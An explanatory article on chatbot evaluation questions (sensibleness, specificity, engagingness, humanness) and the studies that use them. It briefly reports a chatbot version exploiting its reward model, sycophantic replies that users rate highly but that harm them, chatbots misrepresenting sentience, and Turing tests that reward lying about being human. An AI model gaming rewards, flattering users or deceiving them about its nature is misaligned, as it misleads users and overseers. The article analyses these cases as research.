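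Raters also have to notice the error. The instructions in *LaMDA* tell them to judge sensibleness using common sense, not to look anything up. Thoppilan and colleagues give an example of a plausible falsehood, a draft reply saying that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired Miró. Few raters would know unaided that her first solo exhibitions were in the early 1970s, after the paper's dates for Miró's active years.

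The *LaMDA* team measured factual support separately from sensibleness. Its groundedness score is the percentage of responses making claims about the outside world whose claims raters could support from a known source. The largest LaMDA model scored 92.3% for sensibleness but 73.2% for groundedness. This gap suggests that a high sensibleness score is weak evidence of accuracy. It is not a count of the factual errors that sensibleness raters missed, because the two scores came from different conversations and an unsupported claim may still be true.

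Neither question covers empathy or personality. Adiwardana and colleagues acknowledge this limitation when discussing XiaoIce, a Mandarin chatbot designed for long-term engagement with an emphasis on empathy. Volunteers who talked to XiaoIce reported that it showed both empathy and personality, but its SSA was only 31%.

SSA gives no credit for a warm but generic reply, but this can't fully explain XiaoIce's low score, because raters found that 55% of its replies made no sense. The score is also an unreliable guide to XiaoIce because of how it was tested. Most volunteers shared one account, which disrupted the profile XiaoIce builds of each user, and they had no clear way to reset it between conversations. XiaoIce's developers added that the public version was limited.

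Another difficulty is that people are often not specific, so a chatbot that scored 100% for specificity would not be talking like a person. Humans scored 75% for specificity in conversation and 69% in static evaluation, which the researchers attributed to people temporarily lacking ideas, interest or knowledge. Listeners also say things like "Really?" and "Same here" to show that they are following, and these replies are useful because they fit almost anywhere.

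*More than Chit-Chat* (2024) reports that across 150 small-talk conversations, replies from language models averaged 4.54 for specificity, compared with 1.66 for human replies. But the models' replies were also much longer and scored far lower for thematic coherence, at 1.88 against 4.56. More specific replies were less human-like in this setting, even though their specificity would have raised their SSA scores.

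Raters answer the questions about single responses, but their answers can still reflect some problems that develop over a conversation. About a third of basic Meena's live chats contained repetition towards the end. In one, it kept saying that it would love to go to Japan, even when the person asked whether it was lying. SSA was 74% after the team adjusted how Meena chose its words, and rose to 79% when they added a rule that removed repetitive replies. Raters evidently counted repetition against the chatbot, which they could do because they saw the earlier turns. The static contexts, with at most three turns, would rarely reveal such repetition.

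### LaMDA's third question

Thoppilan and colleagues found that sensibleness and specificity were no longer sufficient as chatbots improved. In their example, someone asks how to throw a ball. The answer "You can throw a ball by first picking it up and then throwing it" makes sense and is specific to the question, but it is a poor answer. An explanation of how to hold the ball and swing the arm would be more satisfying, but it would get the same sensibleness and specificity labels.

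They therefore added a question about interestingness. Raters choose "Interesting" if the response would probably "catch someone's attention or arouse curiosity", or if it is insightful, unexpected or witty. They choose "Not interesting" if the response is monotonous and predictable, or if they are unsure. Raters answer this question only for responses they have already called specific, so the interestingness score can't exceed the specificity score. For each quality, five crowdworkers answer yes, no or maybe, and a response passes if at least three say yes.

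On the same 1,477 contexts that the Meena team used, fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) raised all three scores of the largest model:

| Largest LaMDA model | Sensibleness | Specificity | Interestingness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 80.2% | 49.8% | 15.8% | 48.6% |
| After fine-tuning | 92.3% | 79.0% | 25.7% | 65.7% |

The LaMDA team used these questions in training as well as testing. They had crowdworkers label replies from 6,400 conversations, trained the model to predict those labels, and used its predictions to choose between candidate replies. The higher scores therefore show that LaMDA got better at producing replies that such raters approve of. If the raters had a quirk, such as treating any proper name as a sign of specificity, the model could have learned to exploit it. When choosing replies, the team gave sensibleness three times the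 weight of each of the other two qualities, although the headline score weights all three equally.

How LaMDA compares with humans depends on what the humans were trying to do. Its sensibleness and specificity scores average 85.7%, above the 82% that Meena's researchers reported for people on the same contexts. But Thoppilan and colleagues collected new replies from people told to be sensible, specific and interesting, and LaMDA only came close to these on several measures. It beat them on interestingness, but the researchers warn that this human baseline may be weak because the crowdworkers had little training and no incentive to write well. Researchers who claim "human-level" specificity need to say whether they are comparing against people speaking normally or people trying to score highly.

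The team did not study patterns of disagreement between its raters and says it put limited effort into refining the instructions. The results therefore can't be used to tell whether the interestingness question lowered agreement, as the Meena pilots suggest a more subjective question would.

### The questions in other studies and languages

Researchers who reuse SSA often change the questions. Ben Elhaj Mabrouk, Ben Haj Hmida and colleagues (2021) used it in *A Multilingual African Embedding for FAQ Chatbots* to evaluate a Covid-19 chatbot that answered in English, French, Arabic and several African languages and dialects. Three judges rated 100 discussions of 20 questions each, giving 68% for sensibleness and 60% for specificity. The judges labelled an answer specific when it was close to the topic under discussion, which sounds more like relevance. The paper's example of a generic answer,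 "Be safe" in reply to a question about protecting oneself from Covid-19, is close to the topic, so a judge could reasonably call it specific under that definition.

SSA also suits this kind of chatbot less well. When someone asked about something other than Covid-19, the chatbot gave a generic apology. That may be the right response for a public health service, but it scores at most half a point on SSA.

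Bae, Kwak and colleagues (2022), in *Building a Role Specified Open-Domain Dialogue System Leveraging Large-Scale Language Models*, used SSA to evaluate a Korean chatbot that makes regular calls to older people living alone. They did not rely on the human score from the Meena study because the language, question phrasing and chatbot's role were all different. Instead, they transcribed 100 calls in which workers played the chatbot's part, and had independent raters label those as well. Humans scored 95.5% for sensibleness and 83.0% for specificity, while the chatbot scored 94.0% and 77.5%. The human specificity score was 8 points higher than in the Meena study, so the chatbot would have looked more specific than people if it had been compared with Meena's human baseline.

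In the same study, the share of replies judged not sensible varied with the rating procedure. In the SSA evaluation, raters labelled 6% of the chatbot's responses not sensible. In a separate test of the same system, participants pressed a button whenever a reply was unacceptable and then gave the reason. They rejected only 1.9% of replies for not making sense. The conversations and the raters' position also differed, but part of the gap may exist because people let small oddities pass unless they are asked to judge every reply.

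A version of the questions for participants changes the procedure in a similar way. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) takes its wording from *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022). Participants are told to "Mark responses where the chatbot did NOT make sense", and then to mark responses that were not specific to what they had said. The tennis example is unchanged. A response passes unless someone marks it, so doubtful cases now pass by default, the reverse of the rule in *LaMDA*. The wording also doesn't link the two instructions, so a participant could mark a reply as nonsense and leave it unmarked for specificity. Specificity could then score higher than sensibleness.

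### Are the questions still useful?

A sensibleness question can be so easy that every system passes it. This happened in *Investigating Content Planning for Navigating Trade-offs in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue* (2024), where raters judged on a five-point scale whether the meaning of a response was understandable, which is easier to satisfy than making sense in context. Three models had converted scores of 0.842, 0.846 and 0.853, each with a margin of 0.013, so the question couldn't separate them. Their interestingness scores varied more widely, from 0.697 to 0.738.

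The 2025 study that kept the tennis example also asked about emotional connection, understanding of social situations, interestingness and whether the participant would want to talk to the chatbot again. Other recent evaluations leave out both the sensibleness and specificity questions. The criteria in *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (2025) include empathy, trust, proactivity and curiosity. They also include relevance to the prior context, which partly covers sensibleness, and avoiding unnecessary repetition, which guards against one kind of empty reply.

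*Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) argues for looking beyond surface fluency in emotionally and ethically difficult conversations. It uses a language model to judge tone, empathy, ethical guidance and engagement, and word overlap to detect chatbots that keep giving similar replies. *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?* (2026) scores user experience with companion chatbots by averaging ratings of feeling understood, safety, wanting to continue and satisfaction.

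These studies are too few to show how common SSA is today, and several of them test chatbots meant to give emotional support, where other qualities would matter anyway. The original questions may still separate systems that often produce nonsense, such as small models or chatbots in languages with little training data. For fluent chatbots, specificity is probably still more useful than sensibleness, since a reply can make sense and still be one the chatbot could have given to anybody.

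## What do questions about engagingness and interestingness measure?

A sensible, specific reply can still be boring. Researchers who want to know whether people like talking to a chatbot usually ask about engagingness or interestingness, but their questions measure different things. Some are about a feeling (did you enjoy the chat?), some about an intention (would you carry on?), and others about a property of the text (is this reply witty or informative?). These questions can give different results for the same chatbot, because someone can enjoy a chat without wanting to carry on, or receive a witty reply without enjoying it.

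### Asking about enjoyment

*The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2018 chatbot competition that measured engagingness by asking people how much they enjoyed a conversation. A crowdworker and a chatbot each received a persona, made up of a few invented facts such as "I recently got a cat", and chatted for four to six turns to get to know each other. The crowdworker then answered "How much did you enjoy talking to this user?" on a scale of 1 to 4, and the chatbot's engagingness score was the average answer. The winner, Lost in Conversation, scored 3.11 and the runner-up, Hugging Face, scored 2.68. Human partners scored 3.48.

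This question probably benefits from leaving out the word "engaging", because people can tell whether they enjoyed themselves without a definition of engagingness. *The RLLChatbot* (2018) reports that users in the 2017 competition rated engagement directly, along with the conversation's quality and breadth, from 1 ("very bad") to 5 ("very good"). They had to decide for themselves what counted as very bad engagement.

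Dinan's team had two readers score a sample of conversations with the top two chatbots, without knowing which was which, to compare readers' impressions with the participants' own enjoyment. The participants' average scores for these conversations were 3.29 for Lost in Conversation and 2.80 for Hugging Face. One reader's averages were 2.78 and 2.47, and the other's were 2.71 and 2.00. Both readers scored the chatbots lower than the participants did but ranked them in the same order. With two readers and two chatbots, this is slim evidence that readers can rank systems by how enjoyable they are.

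The readers' comments also suggested why Hugging Face had lost, which the enjoyment scores alone could not show. Readers complained that it asked too many questions, and in the logs it began a response with a question word 107 times in 100 conversations, compared with 12 times for humans.

Enjoyment scores are only useful if people answer in good faith. The organisers also collected ratings from unpaid volunteers on Facebook Messenger and Telegram. One volunteer typed little except "Bye" and gave the chatbot 5 out of 5. Many of the volunteers' conversations were senseless, offensive or off-task, and the organisers had no systematic way to remove them, so they discarded all the volunteer results.

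### Wanting to continue, and a checklist

A question about continuing a conversation seems to measure the rater's intention. For example, Li and colleagues compare two speakers by asking raters, "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" But the instructions can change what such a question measures.

In *Towards Coherent and Engaging Spoken Dialog Response Generation Using Automatic Conversation Evaluators* (2019), Yi, Goel and colleagues needed labels for about 160,000 conversation turns from the Alexa Prize. Users had already rated each chatbot from 1 to 5. They found that asking annotators to measure engagement directly took too long, so they used two yes/no statements as proxies: "The system response is interesting" and "I want to continue the conversation".

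The annotators read conversations they had not taken part in, and were instructed to look for "a natural way to continue the conversation", such as a question from the chatbot about the current subject. That is a property of the text, so a reader with no interest in the subject could truthfully answer yes. Similarly, a response was interesting if it contained novel and relevant information, so a joke that added no information would not qualify, even if the reader found it funny.

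The annotators answered yes to "interesting" for 16% of responses and to "continue" for 71%, so at least 55% of responses got a yes to "continue" and a no to "interesting". The same chatbots would therefore be rated very differently depending on which question was used. Yi and colleagues later had four annotators rate responses for engagement from 1 to 5. They described engagement as the interestingness of the response and didn't mention continuing. Agreement between the annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.42.

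*ENDEX* (2022) goes further and gives raters a checklist. The question is "Does the Reply express engagement in a dialogue context?" A reply counts as engaging if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- It is an emotional or informative interaction.
- Its language is interesting, for example funny or creative.
- It actively seeks conversation or asks good questions.

A reply counts as non-engaging if it is generic or makes no sense, if it is plain and doesn't seek a continuation, or if the writer is talking to themselves. One condition is enough for either label, so a funny reply that makes no sense counts as both engaging and non-engaging.

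The checklist covers the text itself, but the worked examples also require raters to predict how the recipient will feel. "You are a god and I love you" counts as engaging because the recipient would probably feel flattered and might want to respond. Three annotators judged each reply, and their agreement was only 0.34 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. Spelling out the definition therefore didn't produce high agreement, and we can't tell whether it helped because no comparison group rated replies without the checklist.

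*ENDEX* trained an automatic metric on people's reactions to Reddit posts, including replies, upvotes and the emotions in the replies. It acknowledged that text can attract attention without being good or ethical, so it subtracted downvotes and gave credit for positive emotional replies.

Their tests also suggest that "engagingness" labels reflect different things in different datasets. A simple rule that detects questions correlated at 0.32 with the engagingness ratings in FED, Mehri and Eskenazi's dataset, but only 0.07 with those in another dataset, PredEng-600. The rule's correlation on FED was higher than the new metric's average of about 0.24. The two datasets also contain different conversations, so the definition of engagingness may not be the only cause of the difference.

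### Eight questions about the same conversation

*What makes a good conversation?* (See et al., 2019) tested which features of a chatbot's replies affect people's judgements, using the ConvAI2 enjoyment question and seven others. The study varied four features of a small neural chatbot's replies: how much it repeated itself, how specific its words were (measured by their rarity), how closely its replies related to the partner's last message, and how often it asked questions.

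They used two methods to control these features. In conditional training, they labelled each training reply with its level of a feature, such as specificity, so that they could later request a particular level. In weighted decoding, they left the training unchanged and made certain words more or less likely as the chatbot wrote its reply. Weighted decoding can force a feature to appear, but it produces nonsense if the setting is too strong. In one example at the highest specificity setting, the chatbot answered a law student with a string of rare words from several languages.

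This gave 28 versions of the chatbot, including the unmodified baselines. More than 100 crowdworkers rated each version, and the researchers also collected conversations between two humans for comparison. Each conversation lasted six turns and used the same get-to-know-you task as ConvAI2. Afterwards, the participants answered these questions in this order, and then one about which persona their partner had been given.

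| Aspect | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Engagingness | "How much did you enjoy talking to this user?" | 1 to 4, from "not at all" to "a lot" |
| Interestingness | "How interesting or boring did you find this conversation?" | 1 to 4, from "very boring" to "very interesting" |
| Inquisitiveness | "How much did the user try to get to know you?" | 1 to 4, from no questions about the participant to too many; 3 is best |
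| Listening | "How much did the user seem to pay attention to what you said?" | 1 to 4, from always ignoring it to always paying attention |
| Avoiding repetition | "How repetitive was this user?" | 1 to 3, from constant repetition to always saying something new |
| Fluency | "How naturally did this user speak English?" | 1 to 4, with higher scores for more natural English |
| Making sense | "How often did this user say something which did NOT make sense?" | 1 to 4, from never making sense to always making perfect sense |
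| Humanness | "Do you think this user is a bot or a human?" | 1 to 4, from "definitely a bot" to "definitely a human" |

The inquisitiveness scale is unusual because its best answer is 3, "Asked about me a good amount", while 4 means too much. This makes the average hard to interpret. A chatbot would average 3 if everyone thought it asked the right amount, but also if half the participants chose 2 and the other half chose 4. Reporting the share of participants who chose each answer would be clearer.

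The version that came closest to 3, averaging 2.94, asked a question in 99.5% of its replies, but only 11.9% of participants said it asked too many questions. Humans averaged 2.63, which by this measure is further from the ideal of 3. See and colleagues suggest that people may accept constant questions here because the task is to get to know each other, and would be less tolerant in ordinary conversation.

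The best amount of question-asking also depended on the rating. Engagingness was highest for a version that asked questions in about 66% of its replies, compared with 29% in the human-written data. The best listening score, after adjusting for harsh and lenient raters, went to a version that asked them in about 49%. These results seem to conflict with the complaint about Hugging Face's chatbot in ConvAI2. Its questions may have been a problem because they ignored what the person had just said, which Dinan's team says makes a conversation feel disjointed.

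### Enjoyable without seeming human

The table shows average raw scores for some of the versions. All the modified versions listed also had repetition control, and the two "more specific" versions used weighted decoding.

| Speaker | Engagingness | Interestingness | Humanness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified chatbot (beam search) | 2.35 | 2.35 | 1.81 |
| Repetition control only | 2.89 | 2.96 | 2.50 |
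| More questions | 3.07 | 2.97 | 2.42 |
| More specific (weight 4) | 2.99 | 3.00 | 2.49 |
| More specific (weight 6) | 2.96 | 3.06 | 2.41 |
| Humans | 3.31 | 3.23 | 3.40 |

Reducing repetition made the most difference on all three questions, but the results for engagingness and humanness otherwise differed. The chatbot version that asked more questions scored 3.07 on engagingness, compared with 3.31 for humans, but only 2.42 on humanness, compared with 3.40. It closed 75% of the gap between the unmodified chatbot and humans on engagingness, and 38% on humanness.

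See and colleagues conclude that a chatbot doesn't have to be human-like to be enjoyable, and that researchers shouldn't treat engagingness and humanness as interchangeable measures of overall quality. The wording of the questions makes this result plausible, since a participant can be certain that their partner is a bot and still enjoy the chat.

The score of 3.07 is probably a little too high because it was the highest of 28 engagingness scores, and the highest of many noisy averages tends to be partly due to luck. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.9, so an average from 100 people has a standard error of about 0.09. Small differences between versions, such as 3.07 against 2.99, are therefore uncertain. But the gap of almost a full point on humanness is much too large to be noise.

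### The interestingness puzzle

The researchers expected more specific replies to be more interesting, but the ratings barely changed. The more specific version with a weight of 6 averaged 3.06 for interestingness, compared with 2.96 for the version with only repetition control. The researchers then asked crowdworkers to read two of the conversations and answer "Which speaker is more interesting to talk to?" The crowdworkers chose the more specific version 84.1% of the time.

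To see how far apart these results are, imagine picking one participant's interestingness rating for each version at random. The ratings had standard deviations of 0.80 and 0.92. If they roughly followed a bell curve, the probability that the more specific version had the higher rating would be

$$\Phi\left(\frac{3.06-2.96}{\sqrt{0.80^2+0.92^2}}\right) \approx 0.53$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. So the Likert ratings suggest a contest that is almost even, while the pairwise comparison was one-sided. For a third specific version, made with conditional training, the two methods even pointed in opposite directions. It averaged 2.90 on the Likert item, slightly below the 2.96 of the version it was compared with, but won 56.2% of the pairwise comparisons.

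It is tempting to credit the new wording, but three things changed at once:

| | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Likert item, 1 to 4 | pairwise comparison |
| Referent | the conversation | a speaker |
| Rater | the participant | a reader |

The pairwise test also had different quality checks. The researchers used 200 extra comparisons between a human and a chatbot to identify poor raters, and discarded those raters' answers. About 300 answers remained for each pair of versions, with an average kappa of 0.6.

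The change of format could explain much of the gap. Pairwise comparisons measure how consistently people prefer one speaker, but not how strongly. Suppose every reader found the more specific speaker slightly more interesting but rated both conversations "a little interesting" on the Likert scale. That speaker would win every comparison, even though the average Likert ratings would be identical.

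See and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that interestingness is especially subjective, so crowdworkers use the scale differently from one another. The spread of the ratings is consistent with this. For the version with repetition control only, it was 0.92 for interestingness, 0.54 for making sense and 0.39 for avoiding repetition. Different people rated different versions in the main test, so their personal standards added noise that the pairwise test avoided.

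Their second explanation is that participants were rating the task rather than the chatbot, because there is a limit to how interesting it can be for two strangers to exchange invented facts. The human scores support this to some extent. Conversations between two people averaged only 3.23, just 0.27 above the version with repetition control.

But the referent is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The enjoyment question was about "this user" rather than the conversation, and the same specific version gained only 0.07 on it. This isn't a clean test, since enjoyment and interestingness are different qualities. To isolate the referent's effect, researchers would need to ask some participants how interesting the user was and others how interesting the conversation was, keeping everything else the same.

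The readers' reasons show what they took "interesting" to mean. Those who chose the version that won 84.1% of the time most often said that it gave more information, flowed better and was more descriptive. The pairwise result alone does not show that its participants had rated it slightly lower than the version with repetition control for making sense (3.50 against 3.68) and fluency (3.52 against 3.66).

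### Do the ratings predict whether people come back?

Some of the best evidence on whether engagingness ratings predict chatbot use comes from Meta. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained chatbot characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators ranked pairs of replies by how engaging they were. The team trained a reward model to predict these rankings and used it to train the chatbot.

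The team then tested each new version for seven days by randomly assigning some users to it and others to the existing version. Without requiring users to answer any questions, it tracked how regularly people used the chatbot ("breadth") and how much active users used it ("depth"). Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased use, with gains of up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

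This suggests that annotators' judgements of engagingness are somewhat related to what users do. But the team also selected training examples using predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs up, so we can't tell from the gains how well the annotators' rankings would have worked alone.

Version 12 was the exception. On prompts from real users, the reward model scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, but depth of use fell by 2.9%. On prompts from internal testers, the reward model scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues conclude that the chatbot had learned to exploit weaknesses in the reward model. This is a reason to be cautious about predicted ratings, but it doesn't show that human annotators would have preferred version 12.

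Enjoyment and the wish to continue can also increase together. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) measures them with separate items and compares a chatbot presented as familiar with one presented as a stranger. When participants disclosed facts first and emotions later, the familiar chatbot scored higher on both.

They can diverge over a longer period. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activations to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. After each conversation, participants rated the AI on a 0 to 100 scale from "boring" to "engaging". This item may be closer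 to interestingness than to the ConvAI2 question about enjoyment, because "boring" is also the low end of the interestingness question in *What makes a good conversation?*.

In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, this difference had fallen to 4 points. Yet at the end of the month, people who had talked to the relationship-seeking versions scored 5.8 points higher on intention to seek AI companionship. They were also sadder when each week's conversations ended, and this gap widened over time.

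Kirk and colleagues found that 45.2% of participants came to like the AI more and also became sadder to stop, while 23.0% became sadder to stop but liked it less. A single question about engagingness or a single session would miss the second pattern. The study doesn't show that these people would have used the AI more, because the sessions were paid and scheduled, and participants reported their own sadness and intentions.

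Actual behaviour after a study can also be hard to interpret. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants used a companion chatbot or played word games for 21 days. Sixty-five people in each group completed the follow-up survey. Only 14 of the chatbot users said they had continued, and the word-game players were more likely to have continued. Continued use evidently doesn't require conversation.

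### Does engaging mean useful or good for the user?

A more engaging chatbot isn't necessarily more helpful. In the four-week trial, participants also rated the AI from "unhelpful" to "helpful". They rated the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging on average over the month but only 0.2 points more helpful, which is well within the margin of error. Conversations about emotional topics started out 2.6 points more engaging than those about politics, but participants found them 4.3 points less helpful over the month.

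The relationship-seeking versions also had no discernible effect on emotional or social health. They improved people's mood right after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month. Kirk and colleagues warn that developers who train on preferences from single interactions will overestimate how much people like relationship-seeking behaviour in the long run.

People may also prefer replies that serve them badly. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) studies the effects of an AI siding too readily with the user in a conflict. Sycophantic replies raised ratings of response quality (regression coefficient 0.375) and how likely people said they were to use the AI again (0.506). They also made people more convinced that they were right (1.077) and less willing to repair the conflict (-0.530). A researcher who asked only about quality and future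 use would have judged the sycophantic AI better.

Conversation length, another common sign of engagement, has the same problem. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. After a chatbot misrepresented its sentience, the rest was more than 50% longer. These are correlations, so the messages may not have caused people to stay. But a chatbot scored on conversation length would still get a higher score for these conversations.

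*Living with AI Companions* (2026) finds that people who used chatbots for companionship tended to keep doing so, and that sustained use predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. Unlike the four-week trial, this study didn't assign people to a chatbot at random, so something else could explain both the use and the lower well-being. Either way, their continued use isn't evidence that the conversations were good for them.

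## What do questions about humanness measure?

A humanness question can be about whether a speaker is a person, sounds more human than another speaker, gave a reply that a person might have given, or seems to have human traits. A chatbot can do well on one of these questions and badly on another.

Different questions about humanness have produced very different results for GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, cite an experiment in which judges who chatted with GPT-4o alone took it for a human 77% of the time. When Jones and Bergen had judges chat with GPT-4o and a real person side by side, the judges picked GPT-4o as the human only 21% of the time. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, told participants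 that GPT-4o was a chatbot, and almost 68% still rated it "somewhat" or "completely" humanlike. GPT-4o played a character only in the experiment with the 77% result, so the questions don't explain the whole difference.

| Type of question | Example | What the rater needs | If the rater knows it is a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | "Do you think this user is a bot or a human?" | A belief about how likely a bot is, and how bots and people differ | There is nothing left to identify |
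| Comparison | "Which speaker sounds more human?" | An idea of how people talk | The rater compares style |
| Resemblance | Might a person give this reply here? | An idea of the range of things people say | The rater sets that knowledge aside |
| Attributed traits | A scale from "machinelike" to "humanlike" | A sense of what the trait means for a machine | The rater describes an impression of a known machine |

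### Picking out the human

When a judge talks to only one partner, the verdict depends partly on how common the judge thinks bots are. A suspicious judge will mistake real people for bots, so a chatbot's score is hard to interpret without the score for real people. *Who are you?* (2026) describes a test in which judges took GPT-4 for a human in 49.7% of games, but recognised real people as human in only 66%.

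Jones and Bergen used Alan Turing's original design, in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and an AI model at the same time and knows that exactly one of them is human. The judge can therefore compare the AI with a person. After five minutes, the judge picks the human and gives a reason. The researchers recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers, and analysed 1,023 games.

The researchers told every language model to convince the judge that it was human. They also gave some models the persona of a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows how often judges picked the AI as the human. ELIZA is a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

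| AI system | Undergraduates | Online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A judge who can't tell the AI from the person will pick the AI as the human half the time. GPT-4.5 was picked 73% of the time, so judges were responding to a difference, but they took it as a sign that the AI was the human. Above 50%, a higher score shows that the AI more closely matches what judges expect of a person, which isn't the same as imitating real people more accurately.

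The results also depend on the judges. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* suggests that the undergraduates did better because they could ask each other about shared experiences and campus details. More time did not remove the problem. Jones and Bergen tested GPT-5 only in a later round of 15-minute games, and it also reached at least 50%.

A small study can easily miss a real difference. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports 36 games in Finnish in which judges could answer "undecided". Their final verdicts were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3, and the model met the criterion for passing that the researchers had set in advance. But the margin of error is so wide that judges could really be right about twice as often as they are wrong. Judges chose "undecided" in 24% of the assessments they made during the games, which revealed doubt that a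 forced choice would have hidden.

### Why identification rewards deception

A chatbot can pass an identification test only if the judge mistakes it for a human. In 19% of games in Jones and Bergen's experiment, judges asked directly whether the other party was human, and a chatbot that answered truthfully would have given itself away. Jones told UC San Diego that for the models, the test is "a game about lying".

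A model may also have to withhold correct answers to pass as human. One judge chose a human because "They didn't know something that any AI should know." Answering a hard question correctly would normally count in a chatbot's favour, but here it can lead the judge to conclude that it is an AI.

Vague replies can also make a chatbot harder to identify, because each specific claim gives the judge something to check. Answering a question with another question has the same effect. Side-by-side judging limits this tactic because the real person may answer directly. Verdicts based on how a speaker handled questions, such as always asking one back, were among the most accurate.

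Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, so the game mostly tested social manner. The reasons they gave most often also had little to do with knowledge. They cited linguistic style, such as a typo, in 27% of cases and the flow of the interaction in 23%. Many had only a gut feeling.

### Differences that people miss

When judges can't tell which answer is the human's, the answers may not differ, or the judges may have missed the difference. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, tried to separate these explanations. More than 3,800 people read pairs of answers to questions about short stories involving irony, deception or misunderstanding. In each pair, a person had written one answer and a GPT model had written the other. Participants had to find the human's answer in some trials and the AI's in others.

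These tasks are logically equivalent, because finding one answer also identifies the other, but participants were better at finding the AI. The researchers measured accuracy with d′, which is 0 when people are guessing and rises as they get better at telling the two answers apart. For GPT-5's answers, d′ was 0.77 when participants looked for the AI and 0.27 when they looked for the human. For GPT-4's answers, it was 1.36 and 1.10.

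A simple statistical model that used features such as typos, punctuation and length separated GPT-5's answers from the human ones with 92.5% accuracy. The answers clearly differed, even though people often failed to notice. These were single written answers, so the result may not carry over to live chats.

Conversations provide similar evidence. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) gave language models transcripts from Jones and Bergen's games, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, picked the human 77.9% of the time. A pass in those games shows that the judges couldn't reliably identify the human, but a better judge might have. Researchers who repeat an identification test years later may get a different score for the same chatbot because people have learned what to look for.

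### Which chatbot sounds more human?

Raters can answer a comparison question even when they know that both speakers are chatbots. Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026) used this format in *HAL* to test whether they had made a model sound more human.

The researchers first built a score for human-likeness. They had GPT-5 guess which speaker was human in 557 of Jones and Bergen's games and explain why. They condensed its 2,735 reasons into 32 statements, such as "Uses lowercase texting style." GPT-5 then rated how well each statement fitted each conversation, from 1 to 5. The researchers used a regression to find the weights that best separated people from AI systems, and kept the 16 statements with the largest weights. The resulting score classified about 77% of the conversations correctly.

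Brief, casual replies had the largest positive weight (1.37), followed by small typos and informal grammar (0.71). Some supposedly human traits counted against a speaker, including natural, idiomatic phrasing (-0.73) and slang (-0.22). Jones and Bergen had told some of their models to use slang, so in these games it may have been a sign of an AI. The statements overlap, which makes individual weights hard to interpret. The weights describe these games and are a poor general definition of how people talk.

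Hasan and colleagues then trained an open model, Qwen2.5-14B, to favor high-scoring conversations. To test it, they asked 69 online participants to play a doctor and chat side by side with two chatbots simulating patients with the same invented biography and medical condition. After at least two turns with each, participants said which was more human-like, choosing from "Certainly A", "Likely A", "Tie", "Likely B" and "Certainly B". A "certainly" counted as a full win, a "likely" as three-quarters of a win and a tie as half.

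Across 326 comparisons, the trained model had a win rate of 61.8%, the original Qwen model 53.6% and GPT-4o-mini 34.3%. The totals imply that only 108 of these compared the trained model with the original, so the 8-point gap between them is less certain than their lead over GPT-4o-mini. Win rates also don't measure whether any of the three would pass for a real patient.

The researchers also asked participants how they had decided. Fifty-five answered, and many gave more than one criterion:

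| Criterion | Answers mentioning it |
|---|---|
| Natural conversation | 24 |
| Brevity | 22 |
| Recognisable signs of AI, such as long dashes | 18 |
| Excessive politeness or formality | 17 |
| Intuition | 14 |
| Casual language | 12 |
| Imperfections and filler words | 11 |

Some of these criteria are unreliable. A developer could make a chatbot seem more human by removing its dashes, without improving the conversation, and a person who often uses dashes would score lower.

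### Could a person have said it?

A resemblance question doesn't require anyone to be fooled. A rater can know that a program wrote "Sorry, I missed that, which train did you mean?" and still agree that a person might have written it. Adiwardana and colleagues used this kind of question when they compared SSA with ratings of human-likeness.

A chatbot can score well on humanness without claiming to be human, but it can lose points for saying that it is an AI. Few people would say "I am an AI and do not have feelings", so a rater who follows the question literally must mark that reply as unlike a person's. Researchers who want chatbots to disclose that they are AI should tell raters how to treat such statements.

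Poor replies can pass as human, just as generic ones can, because people also change the subject and get facts wrong. Raters may also imagine different people when they judge a reply. A precise answer about drug interactions is typical of a pharmacist but not of a teenager texting a friend.

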